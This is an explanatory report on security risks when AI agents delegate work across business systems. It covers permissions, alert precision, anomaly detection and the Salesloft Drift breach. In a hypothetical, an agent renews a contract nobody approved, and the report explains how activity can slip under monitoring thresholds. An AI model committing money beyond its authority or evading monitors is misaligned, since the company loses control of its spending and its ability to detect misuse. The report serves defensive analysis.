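# Risks of AI agents working together across business systems: delegation, speed and monitoring

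## How one request becomes dozens of calls across services

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out tasks by operating other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and search internal databases. Some agents hand part of their work to other agents, so one person's request can set off activity in several business systems within seconds. Some of the risk comes from the agents themselves, which make mistakes and sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The rest comes from connecting them. Permissions pass from one program to the next, the work finishes before a person could follow it, and nearly all the activity in a security team's records is legitimate.

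### Agents, scripts and orchestrators

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Each action is a tool call, usually a request to another service's application programming interface (API), the set of commands the service accepts from other software. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program called the harness turns that text into requests and feeds the answers back.

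Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, argued in a submission to the US standards institute NIST that the harness and the environment around it determine how much damage a failure does. A model that falls for a malicious instruction does little damage in a closed-off environment with few tools, but it can do a lot if it has broad file access and a store of passwords.

An ordinary script also calls other services, often very fast, but it follows steps a programmer set in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the difference with a company whose subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse while an invoice is being processed. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. A script would stop because its rules don't cover the situation. An agent may infer that renewing will keep the invoices moving, and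 pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every automatic check passes, even though nobody at the company agreed to the contract.

Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent when its agents can affect what each other does or knows, for example by sending direct messages or editing the same file. When people design such a system deliberately, it usually has an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, often called sub-agents. A sub-agent may be a separate product that another department built, or a fresh copy of the orchestrator with narrower instructions. Reid and colleagues point out that copies share their flaws, so a mistake in one specification appears in every copy, unlike mistakes in a workforce of independent people.

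### A refund in forty calls

An imaginary online retailer has two agents. A support agent handles complaints, and a refund agent, which belongs to the finance department, is the only one with permission to move money. A customer writes in the web chat that one of the two kettles in an order arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The kettles cost £32 each.

Before the support agent can look anything up, its harness has to prove its identity using a machine identity, an account that belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. The company's identity provider, the service that checks log-ins, returns a task token tied to this agent and this request. The harness then swaps the task token for several access tokens, each a digital credential that lets its holder call one service within stated permissions. OpenAI recommends this kind of exchange, with short-lived tokens, so that a stolen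 token gives access to little and soon expires. Organisations often fall short of this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns of organisations that never change their agents' keys or share one key among several agents.

The support agent cannot issue refunds, so it delegates: it sends the refund agent a message describing what it wants. The refund agent logs in under its own machine identity, checks the order, pays and reports back. The whole run looks like this:

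| What happens | Calls | Identity | What the token permits | Where the record lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a task token; swap it for four access tokens | 5 | Support agent | Nothing yet; a machine credential proves identity | Identity provider |
| Match the e-mail address; fetch profile, postal address, past complaints, past refunds, open tickets | 6 | Support agent | Read and annotate customer records | Customer database |
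| Fetch the order, both order lines, payment reference, shipment, carrier tracking, photo, returns policy | 8 | Support agent | Read orders | Order system |
| Read the refund agent's description; send the task; collect the answer | 3 | Support agent | Send tasks to the refund agent | Refund agent's log |
| Get two access tokens | 2 | Refund agent | Nothing yet; a machine credential proves identity | Identity provider |
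| Fetch the order, both lines and the payment reference again | 4 | Refund agent | Read and update orders | Order system |
| Find the charge; check for an earlier refund, a bank dispute and signs of fraud; create the refund; confirm it | 6 | Refund agent | Read charges; refund up to £200 at a time | Payment service |
| Mark the order as refunded; close the return | 2 | Refund agent | Read and update orders | Order system |
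| Fill in an e-mail template; send it | 2 | Support agent | Send approved templates | E-mail service |
| Add a note to the customer's record; close the ticket | 2 | Support agent | Read and annotate customer records | Customer database |

That makes 40 calls, not counting requests to the language models. The support agent runs its loop four times and the refund agent three. Each turn takes about a second and many of the calls run in parallel, so the job takes around eight seconds. The record is split across six systems. The order system has 14 entries under two identities, and the payment service has six, all under the refund agent's name. The payment entries contain no reference to the support agent or the chat unless someone designed the workflow to pass those details along.

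### The two protocols

The retailer's agents need a common way to connect to all these services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the link between an agent and a tool. Ten agents that each use twenty services could need 200 custom connectors without a standard, but only 30 implementations with one, because each agent and each service implements the protocol once. A service that supports MCP publishes a list of its tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the expected inputs for each. A description can also mark an action as destructive. The harness shows the list to the model, the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, and the harness sends the call and returns the result. Anthropic created the protocol and in late 2025 gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. MCP does not determine how much an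 agent should do with a connection. OpenAI's guide warns that searching tickets and changing records carry different risks, even when the same approved service offers both.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and later also handed to the Linux Foundation, standardises communication between agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable page with its name, skills, address and required log-in method. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which opens a task with its own identifier and a status such as working, completed, failed or waiting for more input. Neither agent needs to see the other's tools or internal reasoning. The three delegation calls in the refund follow this pattern. A2A specifies the structure around each message, but the content can be ordinary prose, which Anthropic observes is harder to validate than the rigid message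 formats of older distributed software.

### How many companies run such workflows

Nobody has a good count of businesses using AI agents, because official surveys measure AI use in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, put the share of American firms using AI in a business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found 35% among businesses with ten or more staff in June 2026, but its list of AI technologies doesn't include agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) groups "virtual agents or chat bots" in one category, so it doesn't count AI agents separately. The closest thing to an official figure on agents is old. A survey of 3,500 British businesses, which Technopolis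 Group helped conduct for the government in early 2025, found that agentic AI was the least used type of AI among adopters.

The best research evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, who surveyed people building agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They kept 86 survey responses about systems in pilot or live use. Where respondents answered the relevant question, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 92.5% served people rather than other software. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of work in advance. The respondents skew toward the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues say their numbers are not prevalence estimates. A ten-step limit also still allows many calls. If a step means one turn of the loop, both agents in the refund example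 stay well under ten steps while making 40 calls between them.

Reid and colleagues heard something similar from a selection of Australian industry representatives in mid-2026. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. In some customer-facing systems, one agent routed a query to a specialist agent, usually as a single hand-off.

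Consultancies, which sell advice on the subject, report higher numbers. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) surveyed 204 American executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 18% said they were orchestrating multiple agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier. The share choosing a different answer, "developing or implementing multi-agent systems", was 6%. It rose to 25% by the third quarter, though KPMG describes that group in one place as having deployed such systems and in another as developing or deploying them. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) put orchestration at 27% across 20 countries in the same quarter that the American survey put it at 9%. Differences in who answered and how they read the question probably explain part of these gaps. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*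 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), had a larger sample of 1,719. In it, 40% of respondents at billion-dollar companies said they were scaling agents, compared with 22% at smaller ones, but the survey did not establish whether those agents work together.

Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of very large American companies are running or building a multi-agent workflow. The share among all firms is surely far lower, but use is growing. The refund example is ahead of common practice mainly because its agents pay out money without human approval.

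### Where the logs go

A company that runs such workflows has to monitor them. Each of the retailer's six systems writes a log, whose entries record the time, identity, action and result. Small collector programs forward copies to a central store, which security teams call a SIEM (security information and event management). The SIEM converts the entries into common fields so that one search covers all of them. It then applies rules, such as "more than 50 refunds by one identity in an hour", and often anomaly detection, which flags departures from a learned or specified pattern of normal behaviour. A match produces an alert, which waits in a queue until an analyst opens it, reads the surrounding entries and decides whether to act.

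OpenAI's minimum list of things to record for agents includes the person or system that started the work, the agent and its task, each action and its destination, any approvals, and what changed as a result. Joining the 40 entries into one trace, the complete record of a workflow, also requires the same identifier in all six logs. If the payment service has no field for it, the analyst has to match entries by time and amount.

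### Three questions about a wrong refund

Suppose the support agent's message to the refund agent reads "refund this order, item arrived damaged", leaving out that the customer wanted only £32 for one kettle. The refund agent looks up the order, finds a total of £64, and refunds all of it. Every token is valid and all 40 calls succeed, even though the customer receives £32 too much.

It is unclear who authorised the payment. The customer asked for less. The support agent had permission to send requests, the refund agent had permission to pay up to £200, and the finance department had set that limit without this order in mind. Anthropic describes similar cases. In one, a user asks an agent to delete last month's e-mails "and" those from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap. Nothing in such a case has broken or been hacked, and Anthropic argues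 that existing security frameworks have no category for it. Delegation makes it harder to establish who authorised an action. The refund agent has to use its own authority because the support agent has no permission to pay. Whoever can steer the support agent therefore gains some influence over payments, a weakness known as the confused deputy. Anthropic lists the question of which permissions one agent should inherit from another among the field's unsolved problems.

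The error also spreads across systems. Eight seconds after one vague sentence, the order system shows a full refund, the customer has an e-mail promising £64, and the customer's record contains a note that the next agent to open it will probably treat as fact. The refund agent checked the request against the order, and the two agreed, but it never saw the chat. Reid and colleagues report that the tightly scoped systems they heard about often pass the entire original context to the next agent, which leaves little room for this sort of misunderstanding. Passing on the chat would likely have saved the retailer £32, but it would help less if the chat contained a false statement, which would then reach both agents.

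People may not notice a problem in time. If the SIEM runs its refund rule every five minutes, the payment waits an average of two and a half minutes to be checked, roughly 19 times as long as the whole workflow took. A person then has to review the alert, and there may not be one, since a £64 refund for a damaged item looks normal. The retailer could require human approval before each payment. That works while refunds are few, but Anthropic warns that people who face hundreds of prompts get used to clicking through them.

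A limit on the payment itself applies whether or not anyone is paying attention. OpenAI suggests asking what is the most consequential outcome an agent can complete before another independent decision. The retailer capped each refund at £200 but set no daily total, so a thousand refunds could total £200,000 overnight without any call exceeding its permissions.

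## Three million agent interactions a day: the arithmetic of false alarms

In June 2026 Codenotary, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, announced that its AgentMon product was monitoring more than 3 million agent interactions a day. The software flagged about 7% of them, or roughly 210,000 a day. At two minutes per flag, checking them all would take 7,000 hours a day, which is the work of 875 people on eight-hour days.

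These are a vendor's figures about its own product. Codenotary does not define an interaction, which could be one tool call or a longer exchange. Its flags also cover very different events, from an agent exposing a password or trying to act outside its approved limits to one that keeps retrying a failed request or uses the language model far more than usual. Codenotary attributes most flags to unsafe or unexpected behaviour by agents inside legitimate workflows, rather than to malware or outside attackers, but it does not report how many turned out to be harmful. The interactions come from many companies, so no single security team faces all 210,000 flags, and many of the flags may never reach a person.

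Still, one large company could plausibly produce this much activity alone. If a refund or similar job takes 40 calls, 75,000 jobs a day produce 3 million calls. The time its security team would waste on false alarms depends on how rare harmful calls are and how often the detector flags harmless ones.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful events that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. An analyst who opens an alert mostly cares about precision, the share of alerts that point to something harmful. A false positive rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless events, which are nearly all events, raise an alert. It's easy to misread it as meaning that 1% of alerts are false.

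Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects these quantities:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all events that are harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose 30 of the company's 3 million daily calls are harmful, and its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches about 30 harmful calls. It also flags 1% of the other 2,999,970, which is about 30,000. Precision is therefore about 0.1%, and an analyst has to open roughly a thousand alerts to find one harmful call. Reviewing all the alerts at two minutes each would take about 1,000 hours a day. The 30 is an assumption, but even with 3,000 harmful calls a day, precision would be only 9%.

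Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly helps, because it finds only about one more harmful call every three days. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% removes 29,700 false alarms a day and raises precision, the share of alerts that are real, to 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one in every 100,000 harmless calls.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins. In its example, a small computer installation writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of the records it flags come from intrusions. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls only to 58%. If it catches them all but wrongly flags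 one harmless record in 1,000, the share drops to 2%. All the anomaly detectors whose test results Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for this example.

Axelsson also expected the problem to persist, because faster computers would produce more records while the number of attacks was unlikely to grow as fast. Agents likewise add records. A refund that a person might complete in a few steps leaves 40 entries when agents handle it.

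Detectors built specifically for agents can also produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for a method that detects failed agent runs, tested on airline and retail tasks with the small language model Llama-3.1-8B. But 144 of the 165 test runs were failures, so a false positive rate of 10% would produce only about two false alarms among the 21 successful runs. If just 1% of runs failed, precision at the same false positive rate would be about 9%, even for a detector that caught every failure. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates, and it recommends setting the threshold according to how many alerts the team can handle.

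### Scoring calls or whole workflows

Scoring whole workflows instead of single calls can raise the base rate. The company's 3 million calls make up 75,000 workflows of 40 calls each. If the 30 harmful calls fall in 30 different workflows, the base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,500. A detector that scores each workflow once, with the same error rates as before, catches about 30 harmful workflows and wrongly flags 750 harmless ones. Its precision is 3.8%, nearly forty times the precision of scoring each call.

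This gain depends on how the harm is spread. If all 30 harmful calls belong to a single workflow, the detector can make only one correct detection against 750 false alarms, and precision is about 0.13%. The detector also needs a trace that joins the calls, and many companies don't have one. If it has to see the complete workflow, it can raise an alarm only after the money has gone out.

Running the old detector on every call and flagging any workflow that contains an alert doesn't help either. A harmless workflow then has 40 chances to set off a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance that none of the 40 produces a false alarm is 0.99^40, or 67%, so the detector wrongly flags 33% of harmless workflows.

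| What the detector does | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each call | 30,000 calls | 0.1% |
| Scores each workflow once | 750 workflows | 3.8% |
| Scores each call and flags any workflow with an alert | 24,800 workflows | 0.12% |

Independence means that a false alarm on one call doesn't change the chance of a false alarm on the next. Real workflows are unlikely to behave that way. An unusually large order, for example, may trip several checks at once. If false alarms always came together like this, only 1% of harmless workflows would raise one, compared with 40% if no workflow ever had more than one. A company can measure where it falls between these limits by running the detector on ordinary traffic. Under independence, keeping the rate for whole workflows at 1% requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 4,000 for each call.

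Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis" problem and admitted he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten log records. Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, addressed it directly by scoring the chain of events around each alert. Their program traced what led to the alert and what followed it, scored each step by how rarely it had happened in that company, and combined the scores.

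A staged attack illustrates the method. A receptionist downloads malware, which connects to other machines on the network. The computer slows down, so a technician runs a diagnostic tool, which also connects to another machine. Both connections set off alerts that look much the same. But the malware came from an unusual website and went on to encrypt files, while the diagnostic tool came from the company's own software store and led to routine commands.

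Hassan and colleagues tested the program on a billion events recorded over five days at NEC Labs America, a corporate research laboratory. An existing detector had raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from staged attacks. The program cut false alarms by 84%, which the researchers estimated would save analysts more than 90 hours a week. If it kept all 50 real alerts, precision rose from 14% to about 50%. But precision started that high because the researchers had staged so many attacks. The same 84% cut would leave the company in the example with 4,800 false alarms a day and a precision of 0.6%.

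Tracing every chain also takes time. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Carbon Filter* that such methods can take over a minute per alert. At that rate, 30,000 alerts a day would need at least 500 hours of computing, which a company can spread over a couple of dozen machines. The delay is harder to fix, since a refund that takes eight seconds would go through before the trace finished.

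### Thresholds for accounts that work in bursts

We have treated the false positive rate as fixed so far, but in practice it depends on the threshold someone chooses, and agents' activity can make a familiar threshold useless. A common rule raises an alarm when an account's activity exceeds its mean by three standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the activity usually varies.

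Suppose an alarm sounds when an account's calls per minute rise more than three standard deviations above its average. An employee's account averages 5 calls a minute with a standard deviation of 3, so its limit is 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 calls. An agent's account averages 30 calls with a standard deviation of 40, so its limit is 30 + 3 × 40 = 150. A thief with the agent's access token could copy customer records using 100 calls in one minute without setting off the alarm, because the account's total would be about 130. The same theft on the employee's account would bring the total to about 105, more than seven times the limit.

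The agent's standard deviation is larger than its mean because the agent works in bursts. An agent that is idle in 64% of minutes and makes about 83 calls in each of the others, enough for two refunds, would produce these figures. The thief's 100 calls would go unnoticed in an idle minute, but in a busy one they would bring the total to 183 and set off the alarm. Using the employee's limit of 14 would catch the thief, but it would also raise an alarm in every busy minute, or 518 times a day. NHIMG's *Why do AI-orchestrated attacks break traditional anomaly detection?*, an advice page on securing software accounts, warns that this trade-off is most severe where there is a lot of legitimate automation.

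The three-deviation rule is trusted because, when activity follows a bell curve, only about one minute in 740 exceeds the limit by chance. When activity doesn't follow a bell curve, the only guarantee is that no more than one minute in ten will exceed it. A company therefore has to measure the false positive rate for a bursty account and can't assume it is low.

The limit can also drift, because many systems recalculate it from recent activity. A theft that goes unnoticed then becomes part of the normal pattern. If the thief adds 100 calls to one minute in twenty, the agent's mean rises to 35, its deviation to about 46 and its limit to about 172. Axelsson mentioned this danger in 2000, writing of an attacker "teaching the system" that the attack is ordinary. Legitimate growth in work also raises the limit. If the company gives the agent twice as much work and every burst doubles in size,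 the limit doubles to 300.

A detector can avoid some of these problems by measuring something other than the number of calls. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), a summary of a conference talk by two members of Salesforce's security team, describes monitoring on Agentforce, the company's platform for customer-built agents. The platform handles about 1.8 million prompts a day from more than 12,000 active agents. The detector tracks how often an agent queries the database in a session, what proportion of the data it reads, and whether it reads fields that agents rarely access. It still uses standard deviations, but compares each session with the history of the user, the agent and the customer organisation. It produces fewer than 30 alerts a day.

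According to the talk, agents are more predictable than people when each has its own profile, because their jobs are narrower. This suggests that the burst example isn't typical of all agents. A refund agent's call volume may vary widely from minute to minute, but the agent may still read only one order and one payment per refund. A thief copying the customer database would then stand out however busy the agent was.

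Thirty alerts from 1.8 million prompts is one in 60,000. Even if every alert were false, the false positive rate would be below 0.002%, close to the level Axelsson's example required. But the summary gives no detection rate, and it describes tuning the detector to produce the number of alerts the team wants. A team can always get 30 alerts a day by setting the threshold high enough, but the detector will then miss more harm. The pilot system took 12 to 24 hours to raise an alert, and each new agent produced extra noise for about two weeks.

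At Codenotary's 7% rate, the same number of prompts would have produced 126,000 flags. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what the two companies count and where they set their thresholds, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often agents misbehave.

### What analysts do with too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention when people receive more alerts than they can usefully examine. One example is the 2013 theft of 40 million card records from the American retailer Target. The company's malware detector raised an alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Hassan and colleagues attribute the inaction to how common similar alerts were.

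In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how analysts judge alarms. They surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. The sample was small, and it wasn't random because the researchers recruited through senior contacts. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate.

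In the interviews, analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from what one of them called "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided to keep for business reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers.

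*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which has a nine-member security operations team. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though software handled some of them automatically from 2020. About 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% were attacks that failed. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so the exact shares may not apply to a bank or a retailer.

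Even 0.01% of 115 million is nearly 12,000 alerts, but the centre suffered only 11 successful attacks in that period. In one of them, an intruder used a badly configured database to take over a server and then tried to log in to other machines 1,069 times, producing the same kind of alert each time. The number of alerts is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks. Four of the 11 attacks could not be detected from the network alerts, so even reading every alert would have missed them.

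*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), published in June by the training organisation SANS, is the newest large survey of security operations centres (SOCs). It covered 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 security leaders. Practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main obstacle, though only 14% chose it, and they also complained of too many alerts with no connection between them. About 79% used AI or machine learning tools, while 36% had made them part of a defined process. The survey covers staffing and tools in general and does not measure how attention falls as alerts increase.

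The closest figures on unread alerts come from the previous year's survey, as reported in SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026). Two-thirds of teams could not keep up, and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which argues for adding AI to SOCs. The paper calculates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. The separate *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives were the leading operational burden.

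*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. This rate matters as much as the detector's error rates. Suppose the company with 30 harmful calls a day has ten analysts, who each spend eight hours a day reading alerts at two minutes per alert. Together they get through 2,400 of the 30,000 alerts. If they pick alerts at random, they will see between two and three of the harmful calls on an average day, or about 8%, even though the detector flags 99% of them.

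Workflow scoring does much better. Even if each of the 780 alerts takes ten minutes to review because there is more to read, the same ten people can examine 480 of them, including about 18 of the 30 harmful workflows.

These estimates assume that analysts recognise every real alert they open. They also assume that analysts give the 2,400th alert as much attention as the first, which seems unlikely. People who approve agents' actions face a related problem, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that sending them every action was less safe than sending them fewer.

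### Accurate alerts about harmless acts

Some vendors argue that agents change the problem altogether. Rozen (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Alert Fatigue in AI Agent Detection* that agent alerts are mostly accurate reports of legitimate acts, so filtering out false positives cannot help. A support agent that answers one question may search a database, call three services and write to a log. Each step really happened, and a step that an attacker caused can look identical. Rozen runs ARMO, a company that sells software for combining such events into a single account of an attack.

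The description of the alerts is plausible. Sophos (2026), a security company, examined a week of data from its customers' Windows machines in June 2026 and found AI agents setting off rules designed to catch attackers, including rules about access to stored passwords. Sophos did not call the activity malicious and considered the rules to be working as designed. Alahmadi and colleagues heard much the same about ordinary software, years before agents became common. None of these sources measures what share of agent alerts are accurate but harmless. Yang and colleagues' 49% is the best available figure for benign triggers, but it comes from a research network and makes no reference to agents.

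The conclusion about filtering does not follow. In Bayes' rule, a false positive is any harmless event that the detector flags, whether or not the rule behind the flag was accurate. A correct alert about a legitimate refund takes the analyst as long to review as a mistaken one. Rozen's argument does show that making the rules more accurate won't remove these alerts. The detector needs more context, such as which agent made the call, what request it was serving and whether that agent normally makes such calls.

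Rozen recommends filtering out harmless events by learning each agent's usual behaviour over two to four weeks and raising alerts only for departures from it. Salesforce's detector works in a similar way and raises fewer than 30 alerts a day, which suggests that filtering helps.

Even if Yang and colleagues' research centre could have removed every benign trigger without losing a real attack, its analysts would still have had about half as many alerts. The share connected to successful attacks would have risen only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

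Combining events also has limits. Rozen calculates that the roughly 12 alerts set off by one attack can be combined into one, which cuts the number by 92%, but that applies to alerts that belong together. In the example of 40 independent checks, most flagged workflows contain a single false alarm, so grouping alerts by workflow reduces their number by only about 17%. The reduction would be larger if harmless alerts also came in clusters, which may well happen when an agent starts a new kind of job.

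Rozen's warning against rules that suppress a whole type of event is more convincing. If the retailer ignored every call to its payment service because nearly all refunds are legitimate, it would also miss a thief who used the refund agent. It could instead stop alerting people to refunds that match the customer's request and the agent's usual pattern, but keep all the log entries so that an analyst who later discovered a theft could trace the calls behind it.

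## The Salesloft Drift breach: misuse of a trusted integration

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot, to query the customer records of hundreds of companies. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and pass enquiries to staff. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. These connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another without sharing a password. The company approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues tokens that Drift stores and presents when it requests data.

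People made the calls using scripts; the chatbot did not make them, and nobody tricked it with a malicious message. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group said the attacker used a Python tool, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The case matters for AI agents because Salesforce received the calls under the identity of an AI integration that its customers had chosen to trust, and agents that work across business systems hold the same kind of tokens.

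*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which lost nothing. By September, when CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the campaign had reached them.

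### How the attackers got the tokens

The intrusion began months before the thefts. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's security page, gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then got into the Amazon Web Services (AWS) account where Drift ran and took the tokens for customers' integrations. The published findings do not include how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

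Drift's customers could hardly have foreseen the breach. Zscaler, a security company, was one of those that lost data. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

### A three-minute export at Cloudflare

The most detailed account of a theft comes from Cloudflare (2025), a company that protects websites and speeds them up. It used Drift for its website chat and Salesforce for support cases, the written exchanges between customers and support staff. Its timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time, runs as follows:

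| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attackers log in with Drift's stolen credential and list the types of record in the system |
| 13 August, 19:33 | They look up how support cases are structured and run a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | They count accounts, contacts and users, study how staff handle cases, and look up the limits on API use |
| 16 August, 19:28 | They count the support cases |
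| 17 August, 11:11:23 | They log in from a new address |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | A bulk job copies the text of the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | They delete the job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare widens its investigation and disables Drift's account |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its customers |

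The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Cloudflare learned of it six days later, on 23 August, too late to keep the records from the attackers. Salesloft had published a notice when it revoked the connections, but Cloudflare had no indication that the notice concerned its own data. Zscaler received its first alert from Salesforce a week after the thefts ended. It revoked its token at once, "even though it didn't really matter by that point", Curry told CyberScoop.

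The attackers got contact details and the text of the cases, but no attachments. Customers sometimes paste passwords, keys or logs into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

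### Why the calls looked ordinary

Salesforce checks whether each request's token is valid and what it permits. Drift's token was valid, and its account had permission to read support cases, so the attackers could send requests through the same API that every integration uses without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. An account that synchronizes two systems also makes many queries at all hours, so a burst of queries at night is weak evidence of an attack.

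Counting calls would not have helped much either. Apart from log-ins, Cloudflare's timeline lists fewer than twenty requests to Salesforce over five days, and one bulk job caused nearly all the damage. An alarm set at 150 calls a minute, like the one described earlier for the bursty agent account, would probably not have gone off even if its threshold had never drifted.

The attackers' activity did stand out in other ways, above all in its source address. Drift's genuine traffic came from a set of internet addresses that Salesloft had made available before the attack. The attackers reached Cloudflare's data from servers at Amazon and at DigitalOcean, another hosting company. Larsen and colleagues also list 18 addresses belonging to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A rule that flagged any use of Drift's token from an address outside Drift's list would have caught the log-in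 on 12 August, about 109 hours before the export began. It would have produced very few false alarms as long as the list stayed current. Most detectors have to learn what is normal for an account, but this rule could have relied on the vendor's list.

The client software was also unusual. A program that calls an API normally sends its name, and one of the attackers' tools gave its name as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". But the sender chooses this name, so a more careful attacker could copy the one Drift uses.

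The queries were also odd for a website chatbot, which has little reason to list every type of record, count the records in each, or check how many API calls the account may make. Cloudflare believes the attackers looked up those limits to stay under them and avoid detection. They then exported a whole table and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. This removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

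Hardly anyone seems to have been watching these signals as they appeared. Salesloft detected the problem on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began. Salesforce alerted Zscaler to unauthorised addresses, but too late. Monitoring is difficult partly because Drift's calls to Salesforce pass between two outside companies and never cross the customer's network. Cloudflare now urges companies to collect logs of these calls, but admits that they can be hard to get.

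### From one integration to other services

Drift held tokens for services other than Salesforce. On 9 August the attackers used tokens for Drift Email, a related product, to read messages in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had been telling customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August Google confirmed the email access and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

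The stolen text could give attackers access to other systems. If a customer pastes a password into a support case, whoever steals the case can try the password on the customer's systems. Cloudflare may have seen an attempt of this kind. On 9 August, the attackers tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but the token was invalid. Three days later, they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests the attackers could have found it in data from another Drift customer.

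No single company could shut all of this down:

- Salesloft and Salesforce together revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August.
- Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.
- Salesforce cut Drift off from two more of its products, Slack and Pardot, and later suspended Salesloft's other integrations as a precaution.
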